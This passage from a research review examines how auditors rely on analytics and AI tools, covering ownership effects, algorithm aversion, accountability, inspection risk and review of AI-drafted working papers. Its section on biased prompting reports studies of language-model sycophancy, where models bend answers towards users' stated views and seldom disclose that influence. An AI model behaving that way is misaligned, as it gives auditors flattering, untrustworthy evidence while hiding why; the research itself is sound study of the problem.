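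The evidence that ownership caused the difference is suggestive. Auditors who developed the charts rated their sense of ownership at 4.7 out of 10, compared with 3.6 for those who inherited them. In the working paper, ownership helped to explain why developing the charts led to more testing, but not why the memo helped auditors overall. The abstract of the published version nevertheless attributes both effects to ownership. The memo mainly helped auditors with above-average empathy, perhaps because they could imagine doing Sam's work. With the memo, the share who pursued or reported the warning rose from 11% to 55% in this group and from 33% to 38% among the rest. These subgroups were small, so the pattern may not hold up in other samples.

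Auditors in a comparison group worked from the figures alone, without charts, and 53% of them pursued or reported the warning, compared with 21% of those who inherited charts. This complicates Barr-Pulliam and colleagues' description of charts as a way to make audits more efficient and effective by helping auditors to adjust their procedures. The group without charts spent about 13 minutes on the figures, while auditors who had developed the charts spent about nine minutes and were similarly sceptical overall.

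Charts therefore seem to have saved time for the auditors who developed them, but auditors who inherited charts were less likely to act than those who had none. If tools only passed on auditors' existing biases, the auditors without charts should have been no more likely to act. Perhaps they had to analyse the figures themselves, and so felt more responsible for what they found.

This matters for AI because few auditors will build their own AI tools. Participants already inherited the analytics they used about 38% of the time, and Li and colleagues expect most AI-based tests to come from central teams. Sam was a member of the audit team, so auditors might feel even less ownership of a test built by strangers on a central team. More practice may not help, since the harm from inheriting appeared only among auditors with more experience of charts.

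Ownership could have a drawback that this experiment was not designed to find. The charts contained a real warning, so auditors who cared about their own test had a good reason to act. If a test wrongly shows that everything is fine, the auditor who built it may be the least likely to question it.

### Asking an AI for the expected answer

The way an auditor words a question can bias a language model's answer. An auditor who believes management's loan loss allowance is sound might ask an AI to "explain why an allowance of £44 million is reasonable". A colleague might ask what allowance the loan files support, without mentioning management's figure. The first auditor has given the AI management's figure as an anchor and asked only for evidence that supports it. An auditor can also introduce bias by uploading management's memo but not the documents that contradict it.

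Tests show that the wording of a question can affect a model's answer. Sun and Kok (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, put biases such as confirmation bias into questions, including some about finance, and found that even subtle ones could significantly change the models' answers. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with the user at the expense of the truth. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions and found that users' opinions affected all of them. The effect depended heavily on how confidently the user stated an opinion, and little on the user's claimed expertise or authority. Larger models were better at resisting wrong opinions.

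A biased prompt is especially harmful if the auditor treats the answer as a second opinion. Suppose an auditor is 60% confident in management's figure and asks a tool that agrees with 80% of sound figures and 30% of unsound ones. If the tool agrees, the auditor can reasonably become 80% confident. If a leading question makes the tool agree with 95% of sound figures and 90% of unsound ones, its agreement justifies only about 61% confidence. An auditor who still becomes 80% confident is about 19 percentage points too confident.

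The best evidence against this concern is Wang's experiment, in which language models almost never lowered their estimates for the client. Career incentives usually move human auditors towards the client's position, but they did not have this effect on the models. Wang had the partner or the client's chief financial officer ask for a lower estimate and hint at a promotion or a job for the auditor. The models complied in 2 of 742 trials, compared with 53 when the same request came with an irrelevant remark about a meeting or an office move. An AI that refuses such requests would give this old bias one less way to affect the audit.

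But Wang's models started from a neutrally worded file, whereas a leading question influences a model before it forms an estimate. *The Price of Agreement* (2026), which tested AI on financial tasks, found that a user's stated preferences swayed the models more than a user's contradiction of their answers did. The models also seldom mentioned the preference when it influenced them, so a reviewer who read only the answer might miss the bias. Adding a step to filter out the preference helped only moderately.

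No published experiment appears to have tested whether auditors bring anchoring or confirmation bias into an audit by the way they prompt generative AI. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) calls the broader question of how far users reinforce their own confirmation bias with these systems "largely unexplored". For the bias to affect the accounts, an auditor has to ask a one-sided question, the model has to give an answer that favours the same side, and the auditor has to accept that answer. Tests on models provide evidence for only the second of these steps.

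The sampling experiments make the first step plausible, because they show auditors adjusting a tool's inputs until the answer feels right. But auditors' expectations don't always favour the client. Auditors with the professional pessimism seen in the older experiments might ask an AI for reasons to doubt the accounts, and a compliant model would give them too many.

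## What decides whether an auditor relies too much or too little

In Peters's experiment, auditors were less sceptical of an automated tool's work than of a colleague's. But in Commerford and colleagues' loan loss experiment, auditors gave an AI system's evidence less weight than a human specialist's.

These two experiments found opposite effects, even though both compared a machine with a person who had supplied the same work. Automation bias and algorithm aversion can both occur because researchers judge them against different standards, but that doesn't explain the conflict here. Unless one result was a fluke, some other difference between the experiments must have reversed the effect.

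### How the experiments differ

In Peters's experiment, the tool had completed a structured task, and an auditor who accepted its work could move on. In the loan loss experiment, the AI advised on a value nobody could know for certain, and the auditor still had to choose a figure. The AI's estimate also contradicted the bank's, so accepting it meant telling management that its profit was too high.

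The studies also used different human comparisons. Peters compared the tool with an ordinary team member, whereas Commerford and colleagues compared the AI with valuation specialists who had advanced degrees. If auditors rated the reliability of a team member's work at 6 out of 10, a machine's at 7 and a specialist's at 8, they would trust the machine more than the team member but less than the specialist, even though their opinion of the machine stayed the same. *The Effect of Opaque Audit Methods and Auditor Ownership on Reliance* (Holmstrom, 2021) cites a 2019 study by Logg, Minson and Moore to support a similar point, that people sometimes rely more on a non-human source than on a human adviser, particularly when the adviser is not an expert.

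Auditors may also trust machines with some kinds of task but not others. Commerford and Holman cite a 2019 study by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, in which consumers were reluctant to use algorithms for subjective tasks that people normally do, even though algorithms often do them better. If auditors are similar, they would accept a machine's work on a structured test more readily than its valuation of an office block.

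How hard it is to check an answer probably matters too, but the direction of the effect is less clear. An auditor who doubts a completed test can repeat part of it, but one who doubts an AI's property values needs a second valuation, which participants in the loan loss experiment had no way to get. Auditors who can't easily check an answer might accept it or ignore it, so they could rely on it too much or too little.

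Because the two experiments differ in all these ways at once, they can't show which difference matters.

### Output that ends work and output that starts an argument

One possible explanation is that auditors accept output that lets them finish their work and discount output that creates conflict. If a tool tests 400 expense claims and finds no errors, the auditor can accept the result and close that part of the file. But if the tool calculates that the client has set aside £3 million too little for warranty repairs, an auditor who accepts the result has to meet the finance director, ask for more documents and perhaps delay signing the opinion.

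Peters's result and the loan loss result both fit this explanation. So does Koreff and Perreault's finding that a tool's reputation for sophistication made auditors more favourable to management's valuation only when the partner wanted less scepticism. The explanation also fits studies of human specialists reviewed by Commerford and Holman, in which auditors tended to accept specialists' conclusions at face value but treated contrary evidence in the specialists' work as irrelevant. If auditors treat people's work this way, their uneven treatment of AI may have little to do with AI. *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (Ulla and Commerford, 2023) also cites earlier findings that people take advice more willingly when it puts them in a better position or supports what they already think.

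But the explanation is incomplete, because auditors in the loan loss experiment gave more weight to evidence from human specialists than from the AI, even though both contradicted the bank equally. For the explanation to work, auditors must also find a machine easier to dismiss. This is plausible, because an auditor who overrules the firm's valuer may have to justify the decision to the valuer, which isn't necessary with software. None of these experiments measured this, though, and auditors' doubts about persuading management did not account for the main loan loss results.

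Conflict avoidance doesn't explain some results. In the experiments by Peecher and colleagues, every auditor heard the same unwelcome conclusion about management's discount rate, but those who had just written about their weakest skills gave AI-based advice less weight. The amount of conflict was the same for everyone, so it can't explain the difference. Auditors in the older experiments also gave too much weight to bad news, which is the opposite of what people who avoid conflict should do. But they were in a laboratory and didn't have to argue with a client afterwards.

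No published study appears to have tested this explanation on auditors. The closest may be a 2018 working paper by Chen, Hudgins and Wright on "directional goals", meaning the wish to reach a particular conclusion. According to Holmstrom, they found that people were less averse to non-human advice when they had no incentive to examine its source closely. This suggests that people look for faults in a machine when they have a reason to want to find them. But the participants were apparently investors, who, unlike auditors, don't have to negotiate with the company's management.

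A direct test would give four groups of auditors their firm's estimate that a bank needs an allowance of £50 million. For two groups the estimate would come from an AI system, and for the other two from a specialist. In each pair, one group would see that management had also proposed £50 million, and the other that it had proposed £44 million. The firm's estimate would contain an error that auditors could find by reading the file. If the explanation is right, auditors should check the AI's estimate less carefully than the specialist's when it matches management's figure, and give it less weight when the figures differ. If they are warier of the AI in both cases, conflict with the client isn't what causes the aversion.

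For now, the simplest explanation for the two opposite results is the difference between an ordinary colleague and a qualified specialist. It requires no assumption about motives, and evidence from other fields supports it. The wish to avoid conflict is more useful for explaining why auditors also neglect unwelcome evidence from people.

### A longer explanation from the specialist

Researchers have learned more about what raises or lowers auditors' reliance on a particular tool than about what makes them rely on it too much or too little. In their experiments, they usually give every auditor the same estimate and vary how it was made or described. More reliance is an improvement only if the estimate is sound, and these experiments did not vary the estimate's quality.

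Commerford and Holman varied how much the audit firm's specialist explained. The 98 participants were audit managers who averaged about seven years in public accounting. Each played the manager on the audit of AG Insurance, a fictional insurer that had set aside $560 million for claims. The firm's specialist thought the insurer needed $588 million.

The dispute was about how much people would drive after the pandemic, since more driving means more accidents. Management expected travel to settle at 16% below its historical level because of changes such as working from home, while the specialist expected 10% below. Some managers learned that the specialist was a human team and others that it was the firm's AI system. Some received a brief outline of the method and assumptions, and others received the same outline plus a section on the factors behind the travel forecast. The table shows the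 average adjustment they proposed, in millions of dollars, out of a possible $28 million.

| Specialist's report | Human specialists | AI system | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Brief | 19.20 | 12.76 | 6.44 |
| Detailed | 15.74 | 16.66 | −0.92 |

Auditors discounted the AI when the report was brief, much as they had in the loan loss experiment, but not when the report was detailed. Commerford and Holman explain this with a theory that people judge a message by simple cues, such as who sent it, when they have little to think about, and by its content when they have more.

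The theory is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than Commerford and Holman suggest. They report "strong support" for the predicted pattern from a statistical test that gave a weight of zero to both groups with detailed reports, so in effect it tested only whether auditors with brief reports relied less on the AI than on human specialists. A better test is whether this gap changed with the length of the report. It narrowed by $7.36 million when reports were detailed, but the 95% confidence interval runs from an increase of about $1 million to a reduction of about $16 million. Neither the rise in reliance on the AI nor the fall in reliance on the human specialists was statistically significant on its own.

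Nearly half of the narrowing in the gap between people and machines came from auditors relying less on the human specialists. If the specialists were right, this made the audit worse, because the average adjustment would leave the insurer's claims reserve about $12 million too low with a detailed report, compared with about $9 million with a brief one. Perhaps the extra detail gave auditors more to disagree with. A firm that judged an explanation only by whether auditors treated people and machines alike would miss the drop in reliance on specialists.

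*Through the Looking Glass* (Watson, 2024), a University of South Florida dissertation, also tested whether explaining an AI tool's process would reduce algorithm aversion. The explanation did not significantly increase reliance, and Watson thinks this was probably because the study lacked statistical power. Further analysis suggested that explanations might increase reliance by improving people's confidence in the AI and their view of its evidence. That justifies a larger experiment, but neither study shows that explanations reliably make auditors use AI evidence more.

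### Hidden calculations and a sense of ownership

Holmstrom tested a more basic kind of transparency, namely whether auditors could see the calculation at all. The 161 participants, almost all seniors at two Big Four firms, audited a client's provision for product warranties. Each produced an independent estimate well above management's, which suggested that the client had set aside too little.

Some auditors read that a predictive model in a data analytics tool had made the estimate, and saw only the inputs and the result. Others read that it came from an Excel calculation, and saw the steps in between. Holmstrom also varied psychological ownership. Some auditors chose which product features to include, such as those that might affect how often a product fails, and explained their choice. Others learned that their team had already chosen. Each auditor opened the sealed envelope that matched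 the chosen inputs, but every envelope contained the same estimate.

Auditors then rated, on an 11-point scale, how likely it was that management's figure was materially wrong. A higher rating meant they relied more on the independent estimate. The four groups' averages were all between 5.3 and 5.7, so neither the hidden calculation nor ownership had a detectable effect on auditors as a whole.

Holmstrom then separated the auditors who knew something about product warranties from those who knew little. Among those who knew more and had not chosen the inputs, the average rating was 5.69 when they could see the calculation and 4.08 when they couldn't. Among those who knew less, it was 5.46 with the calculation and 6.48 without. Hiding the calculation seemed to make the more knowledgeable auditors rely less on the estimate and the less knowledgeable ones rely more.

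This explanation is an appealing way to reconcile the two effects, but the evidence for it is weak. An auditor who understands warranties may wonder what the model has left out, while one who doesn't may not know what to question, which Holmstrom calls potential "blind" reliance. However, the figure of 4.08 comes from only 12 auditors, and the split mattered only after the main analysis had found nothing. The test of whether experience changed the combined effect of hidden calculations and ownership was also not significant at the usual level. The result is worth testing in another experiment, but it isn't yet strong enough for firms to plan their training around.

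Ownership had a similar pattern. Among auditors who knew about warranties, those who chose the inputs gave the hidden calculation a higher rating than those who didn't choose them (5.38 versus 4.08), but among auditors who didn't know about warranties, they gave it a lower one (5.22 versus 6.48). Li and colleagues found that auditors were more likely to follow up a warning from a test they had helped to develop, so ownership may matter more when auditors decide what to do next than when they only rate a risk.

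### Giving the AI some input

Auditors who can't see inside a system might still trust it more if they can influence it. A 2018 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which Holmstrom cites, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly. In *Control issues* (2024), Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues tested this idea in an experiment about farmed salmon.

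Salmon take about 15 months to grow, and there is no effective market for fish too small to harvest. Companies therefore value these fish with a model, whose main input is the price expected once they mature. In *DigAudit*, Eilifsen and Kinserdal describe how 169 Norwegian auditors assessed a disagreement about these prices. The auditors had an average of 9.3 years' experience, and most had audited the value of live fish or similar assets before.

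The independent estimate came from either human specialists or the audit firm's AI system. All the auditors gave their own assessments relevant to the estimate, but only some learned that the specialists or system would take these into account. Both groups therefore did the same thinking and differed only in whether they believed it would have any influence. The researchers also measured each auditor's "locus of control", which is how far people believe that they, rather than outside forces, determine what happens to them. People who generally feel in control might react differently to an offer of influence than people who don't.

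The auditors were more hesitant to rely on the AI than on human specialists, according to the abstract in Robotics & Machine Learning Daily News' *New Findings from University of Alabama Update Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This strengthens the case that auditors show algorithm aversion, because the participants were more experienced than those in the loan loss experiment and worked in another country on a different kind of asset.

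The outcome measure also makes the result harder to interpret. Auditors gave the adjustment they thought was likely after discussions with management, not the one they believed the evidence supported. An auditor who fully accepted the AI's estimate but expected a hard negotiation would give a low figure, so some of the apparent aversion could be a forecast of the client's behaviour.

Letting auditors give input to an AI could be risky even if it makes them more willing to use it. An audit team often gets its view of the business from management. If the team passes management's optimistic price forecasts to the AI, the estimate will move towards the client's figure, and the auditors may then trust it more because they helped to produce it. To show that input improves judgement, an experiment would have to include both teams with good information and teams with poor information.

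### Systems that learn from new data

Auditors may also care whether a system can change its method. Ulla and Commerford compared a static algorithm, which always uses the same factors and weights, with a learning algorithm, which can find new ones as it receives data. They expected auditors to prefer the learning algorithm when the future was hard to predict.

In the first experiment, 100 auditors with an average of 7.5 years' experience audited an oil and gas company. The company had written down a drilling patent by $13.2 million, and the audit firm's system suggested reducing the company's earnings by another $10.5 million. The patent's value depended on gas prices. In one version of the experiment, four price forecasts swung widely and moved apart, while in the other they followed a steadier path. The average forecast for each year was the same in both versions.

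In the second experiment, which had no client, Ulla and Commerford recruited 145 people with business degrees online and asked them to value the patent as managers of the company. After each person gave an estimate, the system suggested a figure 20% lower. The researchers measured the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the gap between it and their first estimate. For example, someone who starts at $50 million, receives advice of $40 million and settles on $42.5 million has moved three quarters of the way, a weight of 0.75.

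The table shows the results of both experiments.

| Gas price forecasts | Auditors, learning ($m) | Auditors, static ($m) | Managers, learning (weight) | Managers, static (weight) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| More uncertain | 6.59 | 4.97 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Less uncertain | 5.74 | 6.73 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

In both experiments, people relied more on the learning algorithm when prices were uncertain and showed no clear preference when prices were steadier. Each result is only moderately strong. The p-values for the combined effect of uncertainty and algorithm type were 0.04 in one-tailed tests, but would be about 0.09 and 0.07 in the usual two-tailed tests. The two experiments are more convincing together because they used different people and different measures.

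Uncertainty mainly reduced the auditors' reliance on the static algorithm, but it mainly increased the managers' reliance on the learning one. Ulla and Commerford suggest that the managers felt attached to their own first estimates and abandoned them only when the algorithm seemed especially well suited to the task.

Participants in the second experiment had no client to confront, but they still moved only about two thirds of the way to the system's figure on average. The auditors proposed about 57% of the possible adjustment, so the prospect of a dispute may have reduced their reliance a little. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the two groups had very different backgrounds and tasks.

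The two experiments show that a short description of a system can affect how much people rely on it. Ulla told Gies College of Business that the way a firm describes its systems "can significantly influence" this reliance. Such descriptions could also cause over-reliance, since a system that learns from new data can learn something wrong. Auditors may also find its method harder to document. Neither experiment compared an algorithm with a person, so they can't show whether learning systems remove algorithm aversion.

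### Showing how often the tool has been right

The most sensible reason to rely on a tool is that it has been right before. Watson found that participants were more inclined to rely on an AI tool when they were given information about its past performance. Aghazadeh and colleagues, who studied managers' decisions rather than auditors', found that stated accuracy rates increased reliance on people more than on algorithms. The two findings are compatible, because a good record could increase reliance on an AI tool but increase reliance on a human adviser even more.

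An audit firm can easily compile such a record for some tasks. If a tool extracts payment dates from contracts, staff can check 1,000 of them and count the mistakes. Compiling a record for loan loss allowances is much harder, because a bank's later losses don't show whether the original estimate was reasonable. Firms therefore know most about a tool's reliability on structured tasks, where Peters found auditors already inclined to trust it, and least on complex estimates, where auditors tend to discount it.

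A model's accuracy record is an average across many cases, but an auditor has to judge one. A property model that was accurate for 95% of ordinary offices may be poor at valuing a half-built hotel. Accuracy figures for similar properties would help the auditor decide when to depart from the model, while a single overall figure might just increase trust in all its valuations.

The table gives the direction of each effect and how much confidence the evidence deserves.

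| Condition | Effect on reliance | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces a human specialist and contradicts the client | Lower | Fairly strong: several experiments with auditors, but the gap disappeared with a detailed report |
| A tool replaces a team member on a structured task | Higher | Limited: one direct experiment, by Peters |
| The specialist gives a more detailed explanation | Possibly higher for AI and lower for people | Weak: Commerford and Holman found neither change to be significant by itself |
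| The AI's process is more transparent | No significant change | Weak: Watson reports low statistical power |
| The auditor can't see the calculation | No change overall; possibly lower or higher depending on knowledge of the task | Weak: Holmstrom found the difference only in small subgroups |
| The auditor chooses an input to the calculation | No change overall; possibly higher or lower depending on knowledge of the task | Weak: the same small subgroups |
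| The auditor can influence the AI's estimate | Higher in research outside auditing | Indirect |
| The algorithm learns and the future is uncertain | Higher than for a static algorithm | Moderate: Ulla and Commerford found the same pattern in two samples |
| People see the tool's past performance | Higher | Limited: one dissertation, by Watson |

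## Whether experience, accountability and review protect auditors

Auditors train for years before they run an audit, and managers, inspectors and sometimes courts examine their work, so it seems reasonable to expect them to follow a tool's wrong answer less often than a member of the public would.

The opposing argument is that people who must explain a decision tend to choose the one they can most easily defend. An auditor may set aside a tool's valid warning if they think inspectors distrust data analytics, or if their manager complains about every hour over budget.

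If these pressures protect auditors, those who face more of them should be better at telling right output from wrong. If the pressures bias auditors instead, their judgements should shift towards whatever their superiors prefer, whether or not the output is right.

### Experts doing familiar work

The most encouraging evidence on experience comes from outside auditing. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed experiments with AI systems that give reasons for their recommendations. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who judged matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with some expertise, such as medical students, but on a task outside their work.

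All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own jobs. Three other studies of experts doing such tasks found some bias, but the evidence was much weaker. (These groups add up to ten studies with bias instead of nine, so the count is approximate.) Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that online workers have little reason to check an AI's answer because they earn more by finishing quickly.

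Auditors do have a reason to check, but the survey can't show that they are safe from bias, because the studies it compares differed in other ways too. Most of those that found bias asked people to predict something, which Ziadeh and Knoche consider harder and more likely to make people rely on the AI. A loan loss allowance is also a prediction, so an auditor assessing one is doing the kind of task that was associated with more bias, despite having the expertise that was associated with less. In Dratsch's study, wrong recommendations misled even the experienced radiologists, who were doing familiar work.

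Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong on the easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. These estimates adjust for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

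This apparently large benefit from training may be due at least partly to the cadets being much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified only 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but each score came from only five attempts, so the adjustment may not have removed the whole difference in skill. They also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used AI.

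Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was about equally common in the two groups, at around 45% of trials. The totals suggest that this figure includes people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it, so it is a poor measure of aversion. The cadets were students with an average age of about 23, so the comparison is about training and selection and can't show what ten years in a job would do.

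Experience seems to help auditors with at least one old bias. Eilifsen et al. (2017), in *Mitigating the dilution effect in auditors' judgments using a frequency response mode*, cite a 1999 study by Shelton in which irrelevant details weakened the judgements of managers and partners less than those of seniors. Experience also seems to remain useful when auditors have AI. In a study described in CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs*, novices with generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it, but experienced auditors with it did best. However, the study tested how well auditors find risks, and an auditor could do well at that without being good at rejecting an AI's bad suggestions.

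Experience can also do harm. In experiments by Peecher and colleagues, the auditors who became defensive about AI-based advice were the experienced ones. Li and colleagues found that inheriting a colleague's charts reduced follow-up only among auditors with more experience of using charts.

### Having to justify a number

Experience reduced the older bias of letting irrelevant evidence dilute a judgement, but accountability did not remove it. According to Eilifsen et al., Hoffman and Patton found in 1997 that this dilution occurred whether or not auditors were accountable for their judgements, and Glover found the same that year. Accountability can make people work harder without helping them identify which facts to ignore.

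It may also change which adviser people prefer. Aghazadeh and colleagues asked 410 people recruited online to imagine they owned a house and estimate its value. Some would use the estimate to decide whether to sell. Others would report it to a lender on a business loan application, so they should have felt more pressure to justify it. After making a first estimate, each person received one 6% lower from either an estate agent or an online algorithm. Some also read that 90% of the adviser's valuations came within $5,000 of the sale price. The table shows the average weight of advice, from 0 to 1.

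| Purpose of the estimate | Adviser | No accuracy rate given | 90% accuracy rate given |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Loan application | Estate agent | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Loan application | Algorithm | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Decision to sell | Algorithm | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Decision to sell | Both advisers combined | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The loan application was the only task in which the accuracy rate did not increase reliance on the algorithm. Reliance on the algorithm didn't fall, but reliance on the human agent rose. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people who expect scrutiny look harder at the 10% of cases where an adviser is wrong, and forgive a person for those errors more readily than a machine.

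Without an accuracy rate, people relied on the algorithm more for the loan application than for the decision to sell, perhaps because a machine's number looks objective and is therefore easier to defend. A follow-up experiment with 101 people gives this explanation some support. When asked for an objective estimate, 54% chose the algorithm as their adviser, compared with 37% when asked for an accurate one, though the difference could be due to chance.

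If auditors behave the same way, pressure to justify a figure might not protect them, but instead increase their reliance on a tool whose error rate they don't know. But the pressure in this experiment was mild. On a seven-point scale, concern about justifying the use of the advice averaged 3.8 for the loan application and 3.4 for the decision to sell, and no lender was going to read the form. The advice was also always 6% below the person's own first estimate, however good that estimate was, so the experiment can't show whether accountability made anyone's final figure better.

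### Inspectors, reviewers and juries

Auditors answer to inspectors, who can review the file long after the audit ends. Cao, Duh and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Auditors’ Reliance on Data Analytics under Inspection Risk*, describe auditors' fear that inspectors will second-guess evidence from data analytics. They tested the effect of this fear on Big Four auditors, after prompting some to think of ability as fixed and others to think of it as something people can develop. A high risk of inspection made auditors with the fixed view rely less on analytics and made the others rely on it more.

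The threat of inspection can therefore push auditors towards analytics or away from them, regardless of how good the analytics are. Perhaps auditors who see ability as fixed take an inspector's criticism as a judgement of themselves and return to familiar methods, while the others take the inspection as a reason to master the tool.

In *Auditing with data and analytics* (Emett, Kaplan and colleagues, 2023), experienced reviewers assessed an audit team's procedures. Half saw a traditional approach, and half saw one based on data analytics that gave the same level of assurance. Reviewers rated the analytics approach lower in quality because it seemed to involve less effort.

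In a second experiment, reviewers read one of two speeches. One praised effort, and the other, which did not mention analytics, argued that good execution matters more than long hours. Those who read about effort again rated the analytics lower, but those who read about execution rated the two approaches about equally. Journal of Accountancy's *Perceptions about analytics-aided audit quality* (2020) reports that participants averaged 17 years of audit experience in the first experiment and 24 in the second. Long experience therefore had not prevented the bias and may have helped to create it. Kaplan told the journal that effort does generally lead to good results. Effort becomes a misleading sign of quality when software does in minutes what used to take a week.

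These reviewers were audit partners and managers who had checked other firms' work for the AICPA or carried out quality reviews within their own firms. Government inspectors might judge differently, and reviewers may have become more used to analytics since 2020. If the bias persists, it should be stronger against work done by AI agents than it was against analytics, because that work involves even less visible human effort.

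Jurors seem to have the opposite preference. In the research summarised in *Do Audit Data Analytics Influence Juror Perceptions of Audit Quality* (2023), auditors were accused of negligence after giving a client's internal controls a clean opinion. Jurors judged the auditors more harshly for testing a traditional sample than for using advanced analytics. When the auditors had instead reported that the controls were defective, their choice of method did not affect how much jurors blamed them.

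So an auditor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to use the tool, but one who fears a poor review has a reason to avoid it. Inspections can also influence which accounts auditors focus on. Detzen, Gold and Wright tested 182 experienced auditors in *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions*. Their results supported the prediction that auditors attend to accounts that inspectors are likely to examine, at the expense of accounts that are likely to be wrong. Auditors may therefore give little attention to an error that a tool flags in an account inspectors are unlikely to examine, even if the tool is accurate.

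### The cost of a false alarm

Most warnings from an analytics tool have innocent explanations, and the auditor has to spend time finding them. In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) varied how often a tool's warnings were false. Practising auditors responded to the warnings with less professional scepticism when more of them were false.

Auditors have some reason to take a tool's warnings less seriously when most are false. If 20 of 100 warnings are real and each takes two hours to investigate, the auditor finds a misstatement for every ten hours of work. If only two are real, it takes 100 hours. But those two misstatements are still in the accounts, and an auditor who has stopped taking the warnings seriously will probably miss them. A firm could reduce false alarms by making the tool less sensitive, but the tool would then miss more problems,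 and auditors who rely on it to flag them would miss them too.

Barr-Pulliam and colleagues also tested whether consistently rewarding auditors for scepticism would help. The rewards helped overall, but not when false alarms were more common, which is when auditors most needed encouragement.

An occasional reward for scepticism can make auditors less sceptical. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes an experiment in which Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer gave 112 auditors with three to five years' experience a case containing a warning sign. Half first read that they had earlier received a reward for reasonable scepticism that had taken time and found nothing. These auditors were less likely to act on the new warning. The reward had surprised them, and in Brazel's words they "decided to quit while they were ahead".

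A second experiment found the same reaction in 36 auditors, but a reward made 52 graduate students more likely to follow up. Brazel concludes that auditors learn at work to expect trouble for being sceptical. The comparison is small, and people who become auditors may differ from students in other ways, but the conclusion fits the outcome effect in supervisors' ratings. In a third experiment, 71 students became better at noticing and pursuing warnings when they believed their supervisor consistently supported scepticism. Students are less likely to have learned to expect trouble, so Barr-Pulliam and colleagues' result with practising auditors is better evidence that consistent rewards work on people who have.

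Researchers have found a similar mix of skill and reluctance in detecting deception. Two of them, Hobson and Peecher, told the Illinois News Bureau that very experienced auditors got better at it after a prompt, while students given the same prompt did no better than chance. Peecher's explanation is that new auditors see fraud where none exists and learn over time not to "cry wolf".

The professional pessimism in older experiments need not contradict this, because a pessimistic rating in those experiments had no consequences for the auditor. Auditors may well be pessimistic about a client's figures and still decide not to act on a warning.

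### Whether reviewers catch an AI's mistakes

Audit firms that assign testing to AI agents generally say people will review the results, but no published experiment appears to have measured how many errors audit reviewers catch in working papers drafted by AI. Hammersley, an auditing researcher, lists an unpublished paper with Leiby and Sims on how changes in technology affect review judgements, so some evidence may follow.

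A manager's review helps most when the manager and the auditor make different mistakes. If the auditor misses 30% of a tool's errors and the manager independently misses 30% of what remains, 9% of the errors get through. But an erroneous memo that convinced the auditor may also convince the manager. If the manager misses 80% of the errors that the auditor missed, 24% get through.

ICAEW's *Testing Gen AI platforms* gives an example of an error that a reviewer would have to catch. The institute asked several chatbots, as part of an audit planning task, to choose a percentage reflecting the risk of misstatement, with 75% meaning low risk. Claude, Anthropic's model, proposed 75%, citing the long relationship between auditor and client and the absence of past misstatements. It missed that a new finance director and high turnover among finance staff might mean weak controls. Each reason it gave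 would look respectable in a working paper, so a reviewer would have to think of something the paper left out to find the problem.

With a person's work, a reviewer can also consider who did it, but this is not always a good guide. In *Can Prior Consultations with Specialists Backfire on Auditors?* (2026), Brazel and co-authors found that managers considered senior auditors more competent if they had previously consulted the firm's technology specialists, yet relied less on the analytics work those seniors then did alone. The researchers worry that this could discourage auditors from asking for help, including those who most need to learn.

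Reviewers may be just as easily influenced by knowing that a machine did the work. The auditors in Peters's study, who relied on a tool's work for their own audit, were less sceptical of it. The reviewers in Emett's study, who graded somebody else's audit, gave analytics lower marks. This difference in roles may explain the opposite results. An AI-drafted paper could therefore get too little scrutiny from the manager on the audit and too much from an inspector later.

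The closest experiment on supervising AI comes from other office work. Emma Wiles and co-authors tested how describing an AI system as an "employee" affected managers who oversaw its work. In organisations that already treated AI as a member of staff, the description shifted accountability from the manager to the AI. In other organisations it had little effect. The researchers expected about 790 participants from HR and finance, according to AEA RCT Registry's *AI Framing and Review Behavior*. The finding may matter to audit firms, since KPMG already talks about agents that manage other agents.

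*The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation* (2007) matched the people who prepared working papers with the people who reviewed them to compare electronic and face-to-face review. A new experiment could adapt this design by planting the same errors in papers that reviewers believe came from either an AI or a junior colleague, and counting how many the reviewers find. It would also need to include papers without errors, because otherwise a manager who queried everything would appear to be a good reviewer.

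## Whether long use weakens auditors' own judgement

Most experiments on auditors and AI take less than an hour, and many participants have never used the tool before. An auditor at a large firm may use the same system for years. In that time, the biases seen in experiments could grow or fade, and the auditor could become worse at judging evidence without the tool.

The biases might grow because auditors lose practice. A junior who approves a tool's results may not learn what a suspicious invoice looks like, as they would by testing invoices by hand for three years. Auditors also get few chances to see the tool fail. If one answer in 200 is wrong and an auditor checks 100 answers a year, they will find about one mistake every two years. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that a long run of correct output makes people complacent. Approving a machine's work may also be dull, and bored auditors may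 put less effort into the rest of the audit.

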